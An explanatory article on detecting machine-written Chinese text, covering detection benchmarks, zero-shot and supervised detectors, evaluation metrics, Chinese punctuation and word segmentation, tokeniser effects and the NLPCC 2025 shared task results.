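# Detecting machine-generated text in Chinese and other languages with few detection resources

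## What does detecting machine-written text involve, and how does Chinese differ from English?

Detecting machine-generated text means deciding whether a person or a large language model wrote a text, using only the text itself, without drafts, keystrokes or an account of how the author worked. A large language model is a program that has learned from a vast body of writing to predict what comes next, and it writes by making these predictions one after another. Most detection research concerns English. Work on Chinese grew quickly in 2025 and 2026 through several large benchmarks and through shared tasks, competitions where research teams run their detectors on the same texts.

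Teachers want to know whether coursework is a student's own, and news and social media moderators want to find disinformation that costs almost nothing to write. *A Survey on LLM-Generated Text Detection* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that machine-written articles increased by 55.4% on mainstream news sites and by 457% on misinformation sites between January 2022 and May 2023. But *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (Geng and Poibeau, 2025) warns that accusing someone based on an imperfect tool can lead to unjust outcomes and damage reputations, and recommends treating a detector's result only as a reference.

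### The task and its blurred edge

The survey treats detection as a yes-or-no question, defining the detector as a function D(x) that equals 1 if a language model generated the text x and 0 if a person wrote it. The difficulty is in defining "generated". Geng and Poibeau compare definitions from the literature, and the broadest includes any text that a machine has produced, modified or extended. By that definition, a student's essay is machine-generated if a chatbot corrected its grammar, though most teachers would probably disagree.

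Newer benchmarks therefore add a class for refined text, meaning human writing that a language model has polished, expanded, condensed or rewritten. In *DetectRL-X*, a benchmark of 3.46 million texts in eight languages including Chinese, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) test detectors on the two-way question and on a three-way choice between human, refined and machine text. They add the third class because institutions generally accept refined writing but restrict wholly machine-written text. They still count machine text as machine text if a model polishes it afterwards.

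Detectors' scores depend on what counts as machine-written text. *C-HAT-Bench* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 17 detectors could tell 5,000 human-written Chinese texts from machine-generated versions. Six language models, called generators, made these versions by continuing the originals, filling gaps in them, rewriting them or writing new texts from summaries of them. On average, the detectors scored 12.0% lower on the last three kinds of text than on plain continuations of a short human opening. A detector that does well on wholly generated essays may therefore do much worse on the mix of human and machine writing that people actually hand in.

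A benchmark also needs correct labels for which texts were written by people and which by machines. Readers can't reliably provide them, since people did only slightly better than chance in the studies that the survey reviews, although Geng and Poibeau point to later work in which people learned to tell the texts apart well. Benchmark builders rely on dates instead. In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, a study of detectors on Kazakh, Ozaman (2026) included a human passage only if it demonstrably existed before 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT.

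### Three families of detector

The oldest detectors apply hand-written rules. Each rule looks for a surface cue, a feature that a program can detect without understanding the text, such as a line break, a comma rate or a stock phrase. *EnsemJudge* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026), the winning system in a 2025 Chinese shared task, included four such rules, which covered telltale strings such as a double line break, phrases that language models favour, the way commas divide a text into clauses, and repeated punctuation marks. Anyone can check why a rule fired. But rules take labour to write, they don't work on texts that lack the cue, and a writer who knows a rule can easily evade it, for example by adding or deleting a line break.

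Zero-shot detectors need no training on labelled examples. They use a language model, called the scoring model, to measure how predictable each token in a text is. A token is the unit in which a language model reads text, and in Chinese it may be part of a character, a character, a word or a longer string. Generators tend to produce likely continuations, so their writing tends to look more predictable than a person's. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, two widely used methods, refine this idea. These detectors still need a threshold for how predictable a text must be to count as machine-written, and setting it usually requires labelled texts. The measurement is also unreliable on short passages, and its quality is limited by how well the scoring model models the language.

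A supervised detector is a classifier trained on texts labelled as human or machine. Developers usually make one by fine-tuning a smaller pre-trained language model, such as RoBERTa or its Chinese versions, on those texts. These detectors do best on material similar to their training texts. In *DetectRL-X*, Wu and colleagues found that they outrank the statistical methods on both the two-way and the three-way task. But they learn whatever separates the human texts from the machine texts in training, even if it has nothing to do with authorship. When Wu and colleagues tested detectors on languages missing from the training data, the supervised ones lost more of their accuracy than the statistical ones.

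Unlike these methods, watermarking works only if whoever runs the generator cooperates, because it plants a hidden statistical pattern in the text during generation.

### How researchers score a detector

Most detectors give each text a score, higher for more machine-like text, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the detector flags a text. For example, given 100 human texts and 100 machine texts, a detector might flag 80 of the machine texts and 10 of the human ones at one threshold.

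Suppose a detector flags 80 of 100 machine texts and 10 of 100 human texts. Recall is the share of machine texts that it catches, which is 0.80. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct, which is 80 of 90, or 0.889. The false positive rate is the share of human texts that it wrongly flags, which is 10%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, 2PR / (P + R), and it is low if either is low. For the machine class, F1 is 0.842.

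The same calculation applies to the human class. The detector labels 110 texts as human, and 90 of them are, so precision is 0.818, recall is 0.90 and F1 is 0.857. The Chinese shared tasks use macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class, which here is (0.842 + 0.857) / 2 = 0.850.

| Detector's behaviour | Machine texts flagged | Human texts flagged | Precision (machine) | Recall (machine) | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
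|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | 80 | 10 | 0.889 | 0.80 | 0.850 | 0.850 |
| Higher threshold | 50 | 1 | 0.980 | 0.50 | 0.745 | 0.729 |
| Coin toss | 50 | 50 | 0.500 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Always "human" | 0 | 0 | none (counts as 0) | 0 | 0.500 | 0.333 |
| Always "machine" | 100 | 100 | 0.500 | 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.333 |

The figure of 0.333 for a detector that always answers "human" follows in three steps:

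1. All 200 texts receive the label "human" and 100 of them deserve it. Precision for the human class is 0.5, recall is 1, and F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5 = 0.667.
2. No text receives the label "machine". Recall for that class is 0, precision is 0 by convention, and so F1 is 0.
3. The average of 0.667 and 0 is 0.333.

A detector that labels every text "machine" also scores 0.333, with the classes swapped. *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (2019) points out that a second formula is in use, which first averages precision and recall over the classes and then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. The two formulas can differ by as much as 0.5, but here both give 0.333, because average precision is 0.25 and average recall is 0.5.

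A detector that gives every text the same answer scores 0.333, which is worse than the 0.5 from tossing a coin. The rule for telltale strings in *EnsemJudge* scored 0.3334 on a balanced test of 11,000 Chinese texts, so it barely separated human from machine-written text. In *DetectRL-X*, the statistical method Lastde++ scored 0.390 at its best threshold. When the threshold had to hold false positives to 1%, it scored 0.335 and flagged almost nothing.

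The macro-F1 from giving every text the same label depends on the number of classes and their relative sizes. The training set of that 2025 shared task held 24,300 machine texts and 8,100 human ones, so always answering "machine" there would score 0.429. With three classes of equal size, always giving the same answer scores 0.167. The 2026 edition of the Chinese task has three classes, human, machine and refined. Bao, Rong and colleagues (2026) won it with a macro-F1 of 0.8888, reported in *EVIL-Detect for NLPCC 2026 Shared Task 6*, which is not directly comparable with the previous year's two-class scores.

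Unlike every number so far, AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that the detector gives a random machine text a higher score than a random human one. With 100 texts on each side there are 10,000 possible pairs, and if the machine text has the higher score in 9,000 of them, AUROC is 0.90. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. A value well below 0.5 means that the detector tends to give human texts the higher scores. One public detector that Ozaman ran on Kazakh had an AUROC of 0.292.

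A detector can rank machine text above human text almost perfectly, which gives it a high AUROC, and still misclassify many passages if its threshold is badly set. One of Ozaman's own supervised detectors reached an AUROC of 0.998 but flagged 7.6% of human passages at its default threshold. Calibration addresses this by choosing the threshold on held-out human texts, so that the false positive rate can be estimated in advance. The estimate is more precise when the sample is larger. Ozaman calculates that with 391 held-out passages, a threshold meant to give 1% false positives will actually give between 0.4% and 2.6%.

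*DetectRL-X* reports F1 at a 1% false positive rate, while *C-HAT-Bench* uses a looser 5%. When *C-HAT-Bench* tests how well detectors carry over to new conditions, it picks the threshold that works best on the labelled test texts. Nobody could do that with real submissions, which have no labels, so those accuracies somewhat overstate how well the detectors would do in practice.

Balanced tests overstate the precision a detector will have when machine-written text is rare. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 student essays are machine-written. The lower threshold in the table, which had a precision of 0.889 in the balanced test, would catch 40 of them but also flag 95 of the 950 human-written essays, so about 70% of the flagged essays would be human-written. The higher threshold would catch 25 and wrongly flag nine or ten.

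### Written Chinese

The basic unit of written Chinese is the character, which stands for a syllable and usually for a unit of meaning. A word consists of one or more characters, with no spaces between words. Readers divide the text into words as they read, and some strings can be divided in more than one way. *Exploring Lexical, Syntactic, and Semantic Features for Chinese Textual Entailment* (2015) gives the example 研究生命還有多少年. If 研究生命 means a life in research, the question is how many more years one can do research. If it is divided into 研究生 (graduate student) and 命 (life), the question is how many more years the graduate student can survive. Most native speakers take the first reading, but the second is possible.

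A program can count English words by using the spaces between them. Chinese has no spaces between words, so every statistic about words depends on the program that divides the text. The best such program in a 2012 competition scored just under 95%. Zero-shot detectors skip this step but depend on a similar one, in which a tokeniser cuts the text into the scoring model's own units.

Most Chinese punctuation is full-width, meaning each mark fills the same square as a character. The Chinese comma (，) and the English comma (,) look alike, but computers treat them as different symbols, as they do the two question marks. Some Chinese marks have no English counterpart, such as 、 between the items of a list and 《》 around titles. Quotation marks vary by edition. Some editions use corner brackets, but the files of three modern novels analysed in *Quantifying patterns of punctuation in modern Chinese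 prose* (Dolina, Dec and colleagues, 2025) used Western quotation marks. A program that counts punctuation marks may therefore pick up differences introduced by a publisher, website or keyboard as well as the writer's habits. The usual precaution is normalisation, which gives human and machine texts the same formatting, quotation marks, dashes and spacing before comparison.

The comma is the most important punctuation mark for detection. Chinese writers often use it to join complete sentences, which is rare in English, and may link a long chain of clauses with commas and no conjunctions before reaching a full stop. Dolina and colleagues suggest a historical reason. Most official documents in Classical Chinese had no punctuation, many older texts didn't distinguish between commas and full stops, and writers adopted Western-style marks only gradually in the 1920s and 1930s.

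Researchers therefore disagree about what counts as a sentence in Chinese. Dolina and colleagues end one at a full stop, exclamation mark, question mark, ellipsis, semicolon or unpunctuated line break. *Annotation of Chinese Predicate Heads and Relevant Elements* (2021) also splits at a comma whenever the clause before it has its own main predicate. A paragraph that is one sentence by the first rule could be five by the second. Average sentence length, a common cue in work on English, means little in Chinese unless the researcher states how sentences were split. The number of clauses per sentence may be more informative, and Wang and colleagues based one of their four rules on the observation that people write more comma-separated clauses than language models do.

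Chinese also has two sets of characters, simplified in mainland China and Singapore and traditional in Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau. The example above uses traditional characters. In simplified characters, 還 becomes 还, which computers encode as a different character. A detector trained on one set may therefore be less accurate on the other. For that reason, *C-ReD* (Qing, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 128,610 Chinese texts from five kinds of writing, keeps 2,000 news articles in traditional characters as a separate test.

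Many people who write in Chinese mix in English, especially for technical terms, brand names and abbreviations. Benchmarks under-represent this mixed writing. Qing and colleagues removed human texts with too much English, and Yang and colleagues set a minimum share of Chinese characters. These filters make comparisons cleaner, but they leave it unclear how a detector would treat mixed text such as an engineer's blog post.

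### In what sense Chinese is low-resource

By most measures, Chinese has plenty of data and tools, although Wang and colleagues call it a low-resource language, meaning one with little data or few tools. *ABAQUS* (Massoud and Ahmadi, 2026) scores 8,168 languages on the text collections, models, benchmarks, grammars, dictionaries and translated texts available for them, and places Mandarin among the top 20. Chinese also has strong models of its own, including Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM and Doubao.

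Researchers now use the term "low-resource" loosely. Massoud and Ahmadi counted 1,073 languages that research papers have called low-resource, some with a few hundred speakers and some with over a billion. *Endangered Languages are not Low-Resourced!* (2021) criticizes the field for applying the term to almost any language other than English.

Chinese counts as a language with few resources only for the task of detecting machine-written text. Of the nine detection datasets listed in the 2025 survey, two include any Chinese. Qing and colleagues add that the early Chinese collections were narrow. Their machine texts came mostly from ChatGPT, with none from the Chinese models that people in China use, and one of the best-known collections consisted entirely of questions and answers. Anyone with access to the models could generate the missing texts, and *C-ReD* and *C-HAT-Bench* supplied much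 of what was missing in 2026.

Kazakh and Urdu are short of training text as well as detection datasets. *FineWeb2* (2025), a cleaned collection of web pages for training language models, holds about 543.5 billion words of Mandarin, 2.7 billion of Urdu and 1.9 billion of Kazakh. Kazakh has its own language models, KazLLM and Sherkala, but their developers adapted both from Llama, an American model.

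Detection data are even scarcer. Ozaman found no multilingual benchmark with Kazakh in its training data. *AI-Generated Text Detection in Low-Resource Languages* (Ammar, Hadi and Butt, 2025) describes its Urdu dataset of 1,800 human and 1,800 machine texts as the first of its kind. Three language models produced the machine texts by rephrasing the human ones. Under a scheme that separates human, refined and purely machine-generated text, they would count as refined, and the dataset would contain no purely machine-generated Urdu.

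According to Ozaman, who checked in October 2026, the AI detector of Turnitin, a plagiarism-checking company, supports English, Spanish, Japanese, Arabic, Dutch, German and Turkish. The list does not include Chinese, Kazakh or Urdu.

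## How does splitting Chinese into tokens affect detection?

Zero-shot detectors score a text token by token, so their results depend on where the tokeniser splits it. Most English tokens are words or familiar parts of words, but two models can split the same Chinese sentence quite differently.

### One sentence in four units

The sentence 你好吗 ("How are you?") has three characters: 你 (you), 好 (good) and 吗, a particle that turns a statement into a question. Computers store text as bytes, each of which has one of 256 values. In UTF-8, the usual encoding on the web, an English letter takes one byte and a common Chinese character takes three, so this sentence takes nine bytes.

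The number of words is less certain. Dictionaries list 你好 as a greeting, "hello", so a program that picks the longest matching dictionary entry splits 你好吗 into two words, 你好 and 吗. A grammarian could count three, because 你 is the subject here and 好 is what the speaker asks about.

Most language models use a fourth unit, the subword, which a program learns from frequencies in training text. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025), a paper on filtering disguised prompts, reports that the three characters of 你好吗 become six tokens in GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Each character becomes two tokens, one for its first two bytes and one for its third, and neither means anything alone. The vocabulary of Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, has single entries for 你好 and for each of the three characters, so Qwen needs at most two tokens for the phrase.

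| Unit | 你好吗 | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes | E4 BD A0, E5 A5 BD, E5 90 97 | 9 |
| Characters | 你, 好, 吗 | 3 |
| Dictionary words | 你好, 吗 | 2 |
| GPT-2 tokens | E4 BD, A0, E5 A5, BD, E5 90, 97 | 6 |
| Qwen tokens | 你好, 吗 | 2 at most |

### Byte-pair encoding

GPT-2 and Qwen both learned their vocabularies by byte-pair encoding, a procedure that began as a method of data compression. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, describe its steps:

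1. Split the training text into stretches, for example at spaces, and split each stretch into bytes. The single bytes form the starting vocabulary.
2. Count how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs.
3. Merge the most frequent pair into a new token, and add it to the vocabulary.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the vocabulary reaches the desired size.

To split a new text, the tokeniser breaks it into bytes and applies the learned merges.

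Suppose a tiny training text contains 你好 four times, 你们 (the plural "you") three times and 好吗 ("all right?") twice. The character 你 occurs seven times, so the first merge joins its first two bytes, E4 and BD, and the second adds A0 to complete it. The character 好 occurs six times, and the next two merges complete it in the same way. The most frequent remaining pair is 你 followed by 好, which occurs four times, so the fifth merge creates the token 你好. If the procedure stops there, 你好吗 becomes four tokens, 你好 and the three bytes of 吗, which remain separate because 吗 was too rare.

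GPT-2's vocabulary was built with 50,000 merges on overwhelmingly English text, so nearly all of them join sequences of English letters. The few that apply to Chinese mostly join bytes that many characters share. The pair E4 BD, for example, begins 64 characters, including 你 (you), 作 (do), 使 (cause) and 佛 (Buddha). These characters are close together in Unicode because it orders characters by graphic components, but they have little else in common. A scoring model with this vocabulary predicts a character in two stages, first its group of 64 and then the character within that group.

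Chinese has no spaces between words, so text can run on for a long stretch before punctuation breaks it, and a tokeniser's merges can cross word boundaries. *Are you going to finish that?* (2026) compared the tokens of several models with the word boundaries that Jieba, a widely used dictionary-based program, found in 1,000 entries from Chinese Wikipedia. Depending on the tokeniser, 14% to 25% of the word boundaries fell inside a token. Jieba also makes errors, so these figures measure only how much the tokenisers disagree with it.

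### Odd tokens in model vocabularies

Byte-pair encoding turns frequent strings in its training text into tokens, including spam. Zhang and colleagues examined the Chinese tokens of more than two characters in the vocabulary that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o and kept for later models, including GPT-5. Six experts in Chinese linguistics, philosophy, sociology and computer science classed 773 of them, or 46.6%, as polluted, meaning undesirable, uncommon or useless in mainstream Chinese. Of these, 459 concerned online gambling and 219 were pornographic. Others were phrases from video sites, such as 在线观看 ("watch online"), or odd phrases such as 给主人留下些什么吧 ("leave something for the master").

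The researchers then trained a classifier on the experts' labels and ran it on other vocabularies.

| Vocabulary | Polluted long Chinese tokens | Share of all long Chinese tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and later OpenAI models | 773 | 46.6% |
| BLOOM | 118 | 1.68% |
| Qwen2 to Qwen3 | 48 | 1.00% |
| GLM-4 | 19 | 0.25% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 17 | 0.17% |
| Llama 3 | 6 | 5.77% |
| Gemma 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.08% |
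| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 0 | 0% |

The percentages imply that DeepSeek's vocabulary has about 10,000 long Chinese tokens and Llama 3's has only about 100, so six bad entries make up almost 6% of Llama 3's total.

Tokens with lower numbers in the vocabulary were usually more common in the training text, because the tokenizer merges frequent pairs earlier. The name of a Japanese adult-film actress has a lower number in GPT-4o's vocabulary than 您好, the polite "hello". Zhang and colleagues infer that the name was about 2.6 times as frequent as 您好 in the training text, and that pages related to it made up about 0.5% of the Chinese part. OpenAI has not published that text, so nobody outside the company can check these estimates. On mC4, a public collection of web pages, the same method estimated that 3.13% of the Chinese text was polluted; the true figure was 2.14%.

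The polluted tokens also cause errors. When asked to explain a Chinese token, GPT-4o succeeded for 88.0% of normal tokens and 43.7% of polluted ones. When asked only to repeat the token, it succeeded for 96.0% and 54.2%. GPT-4-turbo, which has an older vocabulary, repeated every one. GPT-4o probably makes these errors because the spam phrases were common in the first stage of its training and almost absent from later stages.

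Polluted tokens don't identify the author of a text, because a finished text consists of characters with no record of the tokens behind them. If a person types 在线观看, GPT-4o's tokeniser will turn it into the polluted token just as it would if a model had written it. The phrases became tokens because they filled so many web pages. A garbled reply to a prompt with such a phrase might reveal that a model wrote it, but few essays or news reports would contain one. The tokens are evidence about a model's training text, and Zhang and colleagues use them only for that.

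### From token probabilities to a score

The simplest zero-shot score is the average log-likelihood. For a text of L tokens, the scoring model gives each token xᵢ a probability in view of the tokens before it, written p(xᵢ | x₁…xᵢ₋₁), and the score is the mean of the logarithms:

average log-likelihood = (1/L) × Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁…xᵢ₋₁)

Probabilities are below 1, so their logarithms are negative, and a score closer to zero means the text is more predictable. Log-perplexity is this score with the sign reversed.

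Machine-written text on an unusual topic can look human by this score. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a chatbot asked for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The answer is predictable given the request, but a detector has only the answer. Because "capybara" and "astrophysicist" are an improbable pair, the detector may classify the text as human writing. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars both correct for this by comparing the actual tokens with the scoring model's predictions at the same positions.

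Fast-DetectGPT, by Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, calculates a quantity called conditional probability curvature:

d = (log p(x) − μ) / σ

Here log p(x) is the sum of the log-probabilities of all the tokens in the text. To find μ and σ, the method draws a replacement for every token from the model's predictions given the original preceding text, then adds up the log-probabilities of the replacements. It repeats this 10,000 times by default, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the sums. A formula gives the same result directly. The curvature is high if the tokens in the text are more likely than random draws from the model would be.

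Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to three possible tokens at each of 100 positions. The expected log-probability at each position is −0.802, so the expected total, μ, is −80.2, and the standard deviation, σ, is 7.03. A text that uses the three tokens 70, 20 and 10 times has a total equal to μ, so its curvature is 0. A text that uses them 80, 15 and 5 times has a total of −64.2, so its curvature is (−64.2 + 80.2) / 7.03, or 2.3. In Bao and colleagues' tests, human texts clustered near 0 and machine texts around 3.

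Binoculars uses a ratio and two models. Its numerator is the log-perplexity of the text under the first model. Its denominator, the log cross-perplexity, measures how unpredictable the first model's expectations are to the second:

log cross-perplexity = −(1/L) × Σᵢ Σᵥ p₁(v | x₁…xᵢ₋₁) × log p₂(v | x₁…xᵢ₋₁)

The inner sum runs over every entry v in the vocabulary. If both models give the probabilities in the example, the denominator is 0.802. The first text then has a ratio of 0.802 / 0.802, or 1.0, and the second has 0.642 / 0.802, or 0.80. Hans and colleagues treat any ratio below 0.901 as machine-generated, so Binoculars would flag only the second.

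The two models need the same tokeniser because the inner sum multiplies the first model's probability for each vocabulary entry by the logarithm of the second model's probability for the same entry at the same position in the text. The entries in GPT-2 and Qwen would not correspond, because GPT-2 has about 50,000 and Qwen about 151,000, and the same entry number usually stands for a different string in each. The positions would not correspond either, because GPT-2 splits 你好吗 into six tokens and Qwen splits it into at most two. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) derives the same condition for two-model scores in general. Fast-DetectGPT also needs a common tokeniser when one model draws the replacements and another scores them.

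Using a Chinese model in Binoculars requires replacing both of its standard models, which are versions of Falcon-7B. The replacements could be the base and chat versions of one Chinese model. Hans and colleagues found that Binoculars missed many machine-generated texts in languages that Falcon handled poorly, and they expected a stronger multilingual pair to do better. *VietBinoculars* (2025) added a Vietnamese model because Falcon's training text was mainly English and French.

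### Scores per token and per character

A per-token average depends on the number of tokens, which can differ between two texts of 100 characters each, even when the same model scores both. A text full of personal names and rare characters has more tokens than one made up of everyday words, because the tokeniser splits names and rare characters more finely, while many everyday words are single tokens.

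| | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| Characters | 100 | 100 |
| Tokens | 60 | 90 |
| Total log-probability | −150 | −180 |
| Average per token | −2.5 | −2.0 |
| Average per character | −1.5 | −1.8 |

Text B is less predictable overall, and the average per character reflects this. The average per token puts the two texts in the opposite order, because B's total is spread over more tokens. A detector with a threshold of −2.2 per token would flag B as machine-written and pass A. A per-token threshold also applies only to the tokeniser it was set for. If another model gave Text A the same total but split it into 200 tokens, the average would rise from −2.5 to −0.75 with no change in the text.

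The two more elaborate scores respond differently. In Binoculars, the factor 1/L appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, so the number of tokens has no direct effect, though the way the text is split still determines what the models have to predict at each position. The curvature in Fast-DetectGPT has no such factor and grows with the square root of the number of positions if all else stays the same. With 400 positions instead of 100, the machine-like text in the earlier example would have a curvature of 4.5. But splitting a character into two tokens divides one choice into two smaller ones rather than adding a second of the same kind, so the net effect on the curvature is hard to predict.

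One remedy is to add up log-probabilities over the same stretch of text instead of averaging them over tokens. If GPT-2 splits a character in two, the chain rule of probability gives the character's log-probability as the sum of those of its two pieces. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026), a paper on training language models, uses such sums to compare two models with different tokenisers. When one model's token lies inside a single token of the other, it contributes its full log-probability to that token. When it overlaps several, the method divides its log-probability among them with weights that add up to 1, so the total for the text stays the same. To transfer GPT-2's log-probabilities for 你好吗 to Qwen's tokens, one would add the first four for 你好 and the last two for 吗.

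Bytes are the natural common unit for comparing models, since every tokeniser's output maps back to them. *Origin Tracing and Detecting of LLMs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses them in Sniffer, a tool that guesses which model wrote a text by comparing how several models score it. Sniffer maps each model's tokens to bytes, then regroups the bytes into one list of units shared by all the models. When a unit contains several tokens, however, Sniffer averages their scores, so the result still depends on how finely each model splits the text. Adding the scores instead would avoid this.

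A simpler correction is to divide the total log-probability by the number of bytes. *TokSuite* (2025), a study of how tokenisers change the behaviour of language models, does this in its evaluations. A Chinese character counts for three bytes and an English letter for one, so the result for pure Chinese text is almost exactly a third of the average per character, but the two measures can diverge in mixed text.

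Detectors could also avoid tokens altogether by using probabilities for bytes. *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (2024) proves that any token-based model has a statistically equivalent model that predicts bytes, and shows how to calculate that model's probabilities without retraining. In principle, this would let Binoculars pair models with different tokenisers. However, the calculation is slow. In *TokSuite*, an evaluation that usually took a few minutes took several hours on just 40 examples. *NormDetect* (2026) notes that the model pairs behind zero-shot detectors still work on subword tokens.

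### Word boundaries

Qing and colleagues say that methods made for English can't be applied directly to Chinese, partly because Chinese is hard to divide into words. This affects only detectors that use words, and zero-shot detectors don't use them. A search for a fixed string of characters doesn't need word boundaries either, but it may match characters that belong to different words. In the earlier example 研究生命, a search for 研究生 ("graduate student") finds a match even if the writer meant 研究 ("research") and 生命 ("life").

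Mistakes in dividing a text into words distort word counts, average word length and variety of vocabulary. For example, if a program wrongly splits 研究生命 into 研究生 ("graduate student") and 命 ("fate") instead of 研究 ("research") and 生命 ("life"), it misses both correct words and replaces two two-character words with a three-character word and a one-character word. A program that gets 95% of words right will still make about ten errors in a 200-word passage.

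Splitting errors can create a false cue if they are more common in one kind of writing, whereas random errors would only blur a real one. Existing programs struggle with the slang, informal language and new terms of online posts, according to *Enhancing tokenization accuracy with dynamic patterns* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method that learns new expressions from LIHKG, a Hong Kong discussion forum, as they spread. A program that lacks a slang word will often cut it into single characters. If the human half of a dataset comes from such a forum and the machine half is in standard Chinese, the human texts will seem to have shorter words. A detector could learn this difference, which comes from the program's dictionary and the choice of sources, and would then fail on formal human writing.

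Chinese versions of BERT, the type of model behind many supervised detectors, avoid the problem by treating every Chinese character as a token. Yang and colleagues tested a Chinese detector based on one of them, RoBERTa-wwm-ext, where "wwm" stands for whole-word masking. During its original training, the model had to guess hidden characters, and a segmentation program identified words so that all the characters in a word were hidden together. Segmentation errors could therefore affect what the model learned, but the finished detector splits text into characters without a segmentation program.

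Tokenisation also determines how much of a text a detector can use. Many supervised detectors accept at most 512 tokens, which is about 510 characters for a Chinese BERT. OpenAI's older detector uses the English RoBERTa, which has GPT-2's vocabulary, so at two tokens per character it can use only about 250 characters. Qing and colleagues cut texts off at 512 tokens when they tested it, although their news articles could be up to 800 characters long. Yang and colleagues, whose texts averaged about 1,250 characters, avoided cutting them off by scoring overlapping windows of 512 tokens and averaging the results.

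### What experiments have measured

No published experiment appears to have tested a zero-shot detector on the same Chinese texts while changing only its tokeniser or only its scoring model. Yang and colleagues state that the cues for detecting Chinese text are sensitive to tokenisation, but their experiments instead vary the kind of human-machine collaboration, the type of writing and the generator.

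Qing and colleagues used several scoring models, but their results don't isolate the effect of the model. They ran most of their zero-shot methods with GPT-J, an English-centred model that has GPT-2's vocabulary and so breaks most Chinese characters into pieces. They ran two others with Falcon and Llama 2, as the developers of those methods recommend. The method that used Llama 2 did best of the zero-shot methods on every kind of writing, but either the method or the model could be the reason.

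The same study shows that much of the signal survives when a tokeniser breaks up characters. With GPT-J as the scoring model, plain log-likelihood reached an AUROC of 0.934 on answers from a question-and-answer site. The larger version of OpenAI's detector had an AUROC of 0.403, worse than guessing, on academic writing by GPT-4o, but 0.987 after training on the new Chinese texts. Its tokeniser did not change, so its initial failure must have come mainly from its training on GPT-2's English output, and hardly at all from the way it splits characters.

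Li and colleagues tested Sniffer on Chinese, replacing its English scoring models with four Chinese ones. It identified the correct source for 79.8% of texts, choosing among six models and human writers. In English, it was correct for 86.0%, choosing among four groups of models and human writers. Because the languages, texts, scoring models and number of options all differ, the gap doesn't show how tokenisation affects detection.

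Some indirect evidence from English suggests that a mismatch between the generator's tokens and the detector's has little effect. Bao and colleagues tested Fast-DetectGPT first with each generator as its own scoring model, and then with GPT-J and GPT-Neo as substitutes, which both use GPT-2's vocabulary. The switch lowered the AUROC by 0.034 for texts by OPT, which has the same vocabulary, and by 0.035 for texts by GPT-NeoX, which has a different one. But English tokenisers agree on most common words, and OPT and GPT-NeoX differ in other ways too. The tokens differ much more between a Chinese generator that writes in whole words and a scoring model that works in fragments of characters.

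Only one experiment changes the tokeniser alone, and it tests watermarks. *ByteMark* (2026) kept the generated texts fixed and replaced the detector's tokeniser with those of six other models, including Qwen. Most watermarking methods largely stopped working, while a watermark defined on bytes gave exactly the same scores. Ordinary watermarks fail because their hidden pattern is a choice of particular tokens, which a detector can't recover if it splits the text differently. This result does not carry over to zero-shot detectors, because they measure predictability, which at least partly survives a change of tokeniser.

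The missing experiment would not be hard to run. *TokSuite* trained a set of language models that differ only in their tokenisers. If researchers used such models to score the same human and machine texts in Chinese, any difference in the results would come from the tokeniser.

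## How much do special tokens, repeated punctuation and stock phrases reveal by themselves?

EnsemJudge, Wang and colleagues' winning system in the 2025 Chinese shared task, used surface cues such as line breaks and stock phrases as separate detectors alongside zero-shot and supervised ones. They published a score for each detector. Two of the four hand-written rules rarely changed a label, and the other two scored less than 0.1 above chance. A simple count of ordinary tokens did much better than any of the four.

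### The 2025 shared task

NLP2CT, a laboratory at the University of Macau, organised the shared task at NLPCC, a Chinese conference on language processing. According to its *NLPCC2025 Shared-Task 1* (2025), the 32,400 training texts came in equal parts from restaurant reviews, news and abstracts of academic papers. Each part had 2,700 human texts and 2,700 from each of three generators, GPT-4o, GLM-4-flash and Qwen-turbo. Teams had another 2,800 texts for tuning and could not use outside data.

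The test texts were stories, a genre absent from the training data, and the machine versions came from DeepSeek-V3, a generator also absent from it. The organisers started with 2,000 pairs of human and machine stories, which they called the normal condition. They then reused the last 500 pairs seven times:

- **Mixed:** they inserted human writing into the machine texts, up to just under half of the content.
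- **Paraphrased:** they translated the machine texts into English and back into Chinese.
- **Perturbed:** they replaced fewer than 5% of the characters in the machine texts with characters that look similar.
- **Short:** they cut the human and machine texts to about 64, 128, 256 and 512 characters, which gave four more conditions.

The full test has 11,000 texts, half of them human. But 8,000 of the texts come from 500 pairs, so an overall score depends heavily on a small set of stories in one genre from one generator.

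EnsemJudge came first among the 22 teams in the results with 0.9904, the average of its macro-F1 in the normal, altered and short conditions. The second team scored 0.9571. Wang and colleagues report 0.9922 in their paper, but they pool all 11,000 texts instead of averaging the three conditions. Their scores on the short texts are also slightly higher than the official ones, so the published system may differ a little from the one they submitted.

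### Four rules and a token count

Wang and colleagues describe each rule in a phrase or two. SpecialToken looks for telltale strings such as a double line break, which they say is typically found only in machine text. Chatbots often format their answers in Markdown, a simple markup language in which a blank line separates paragraphs, and this is probably where the breaks come from. (The rule has nothing to do with the control symbols that machine learning usually calls special tokens.)

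ConsecutivePunctuation, by contrast, checks for repeated marks, such as ！！！ or ？？, and counts them as a sign of informal human writing.

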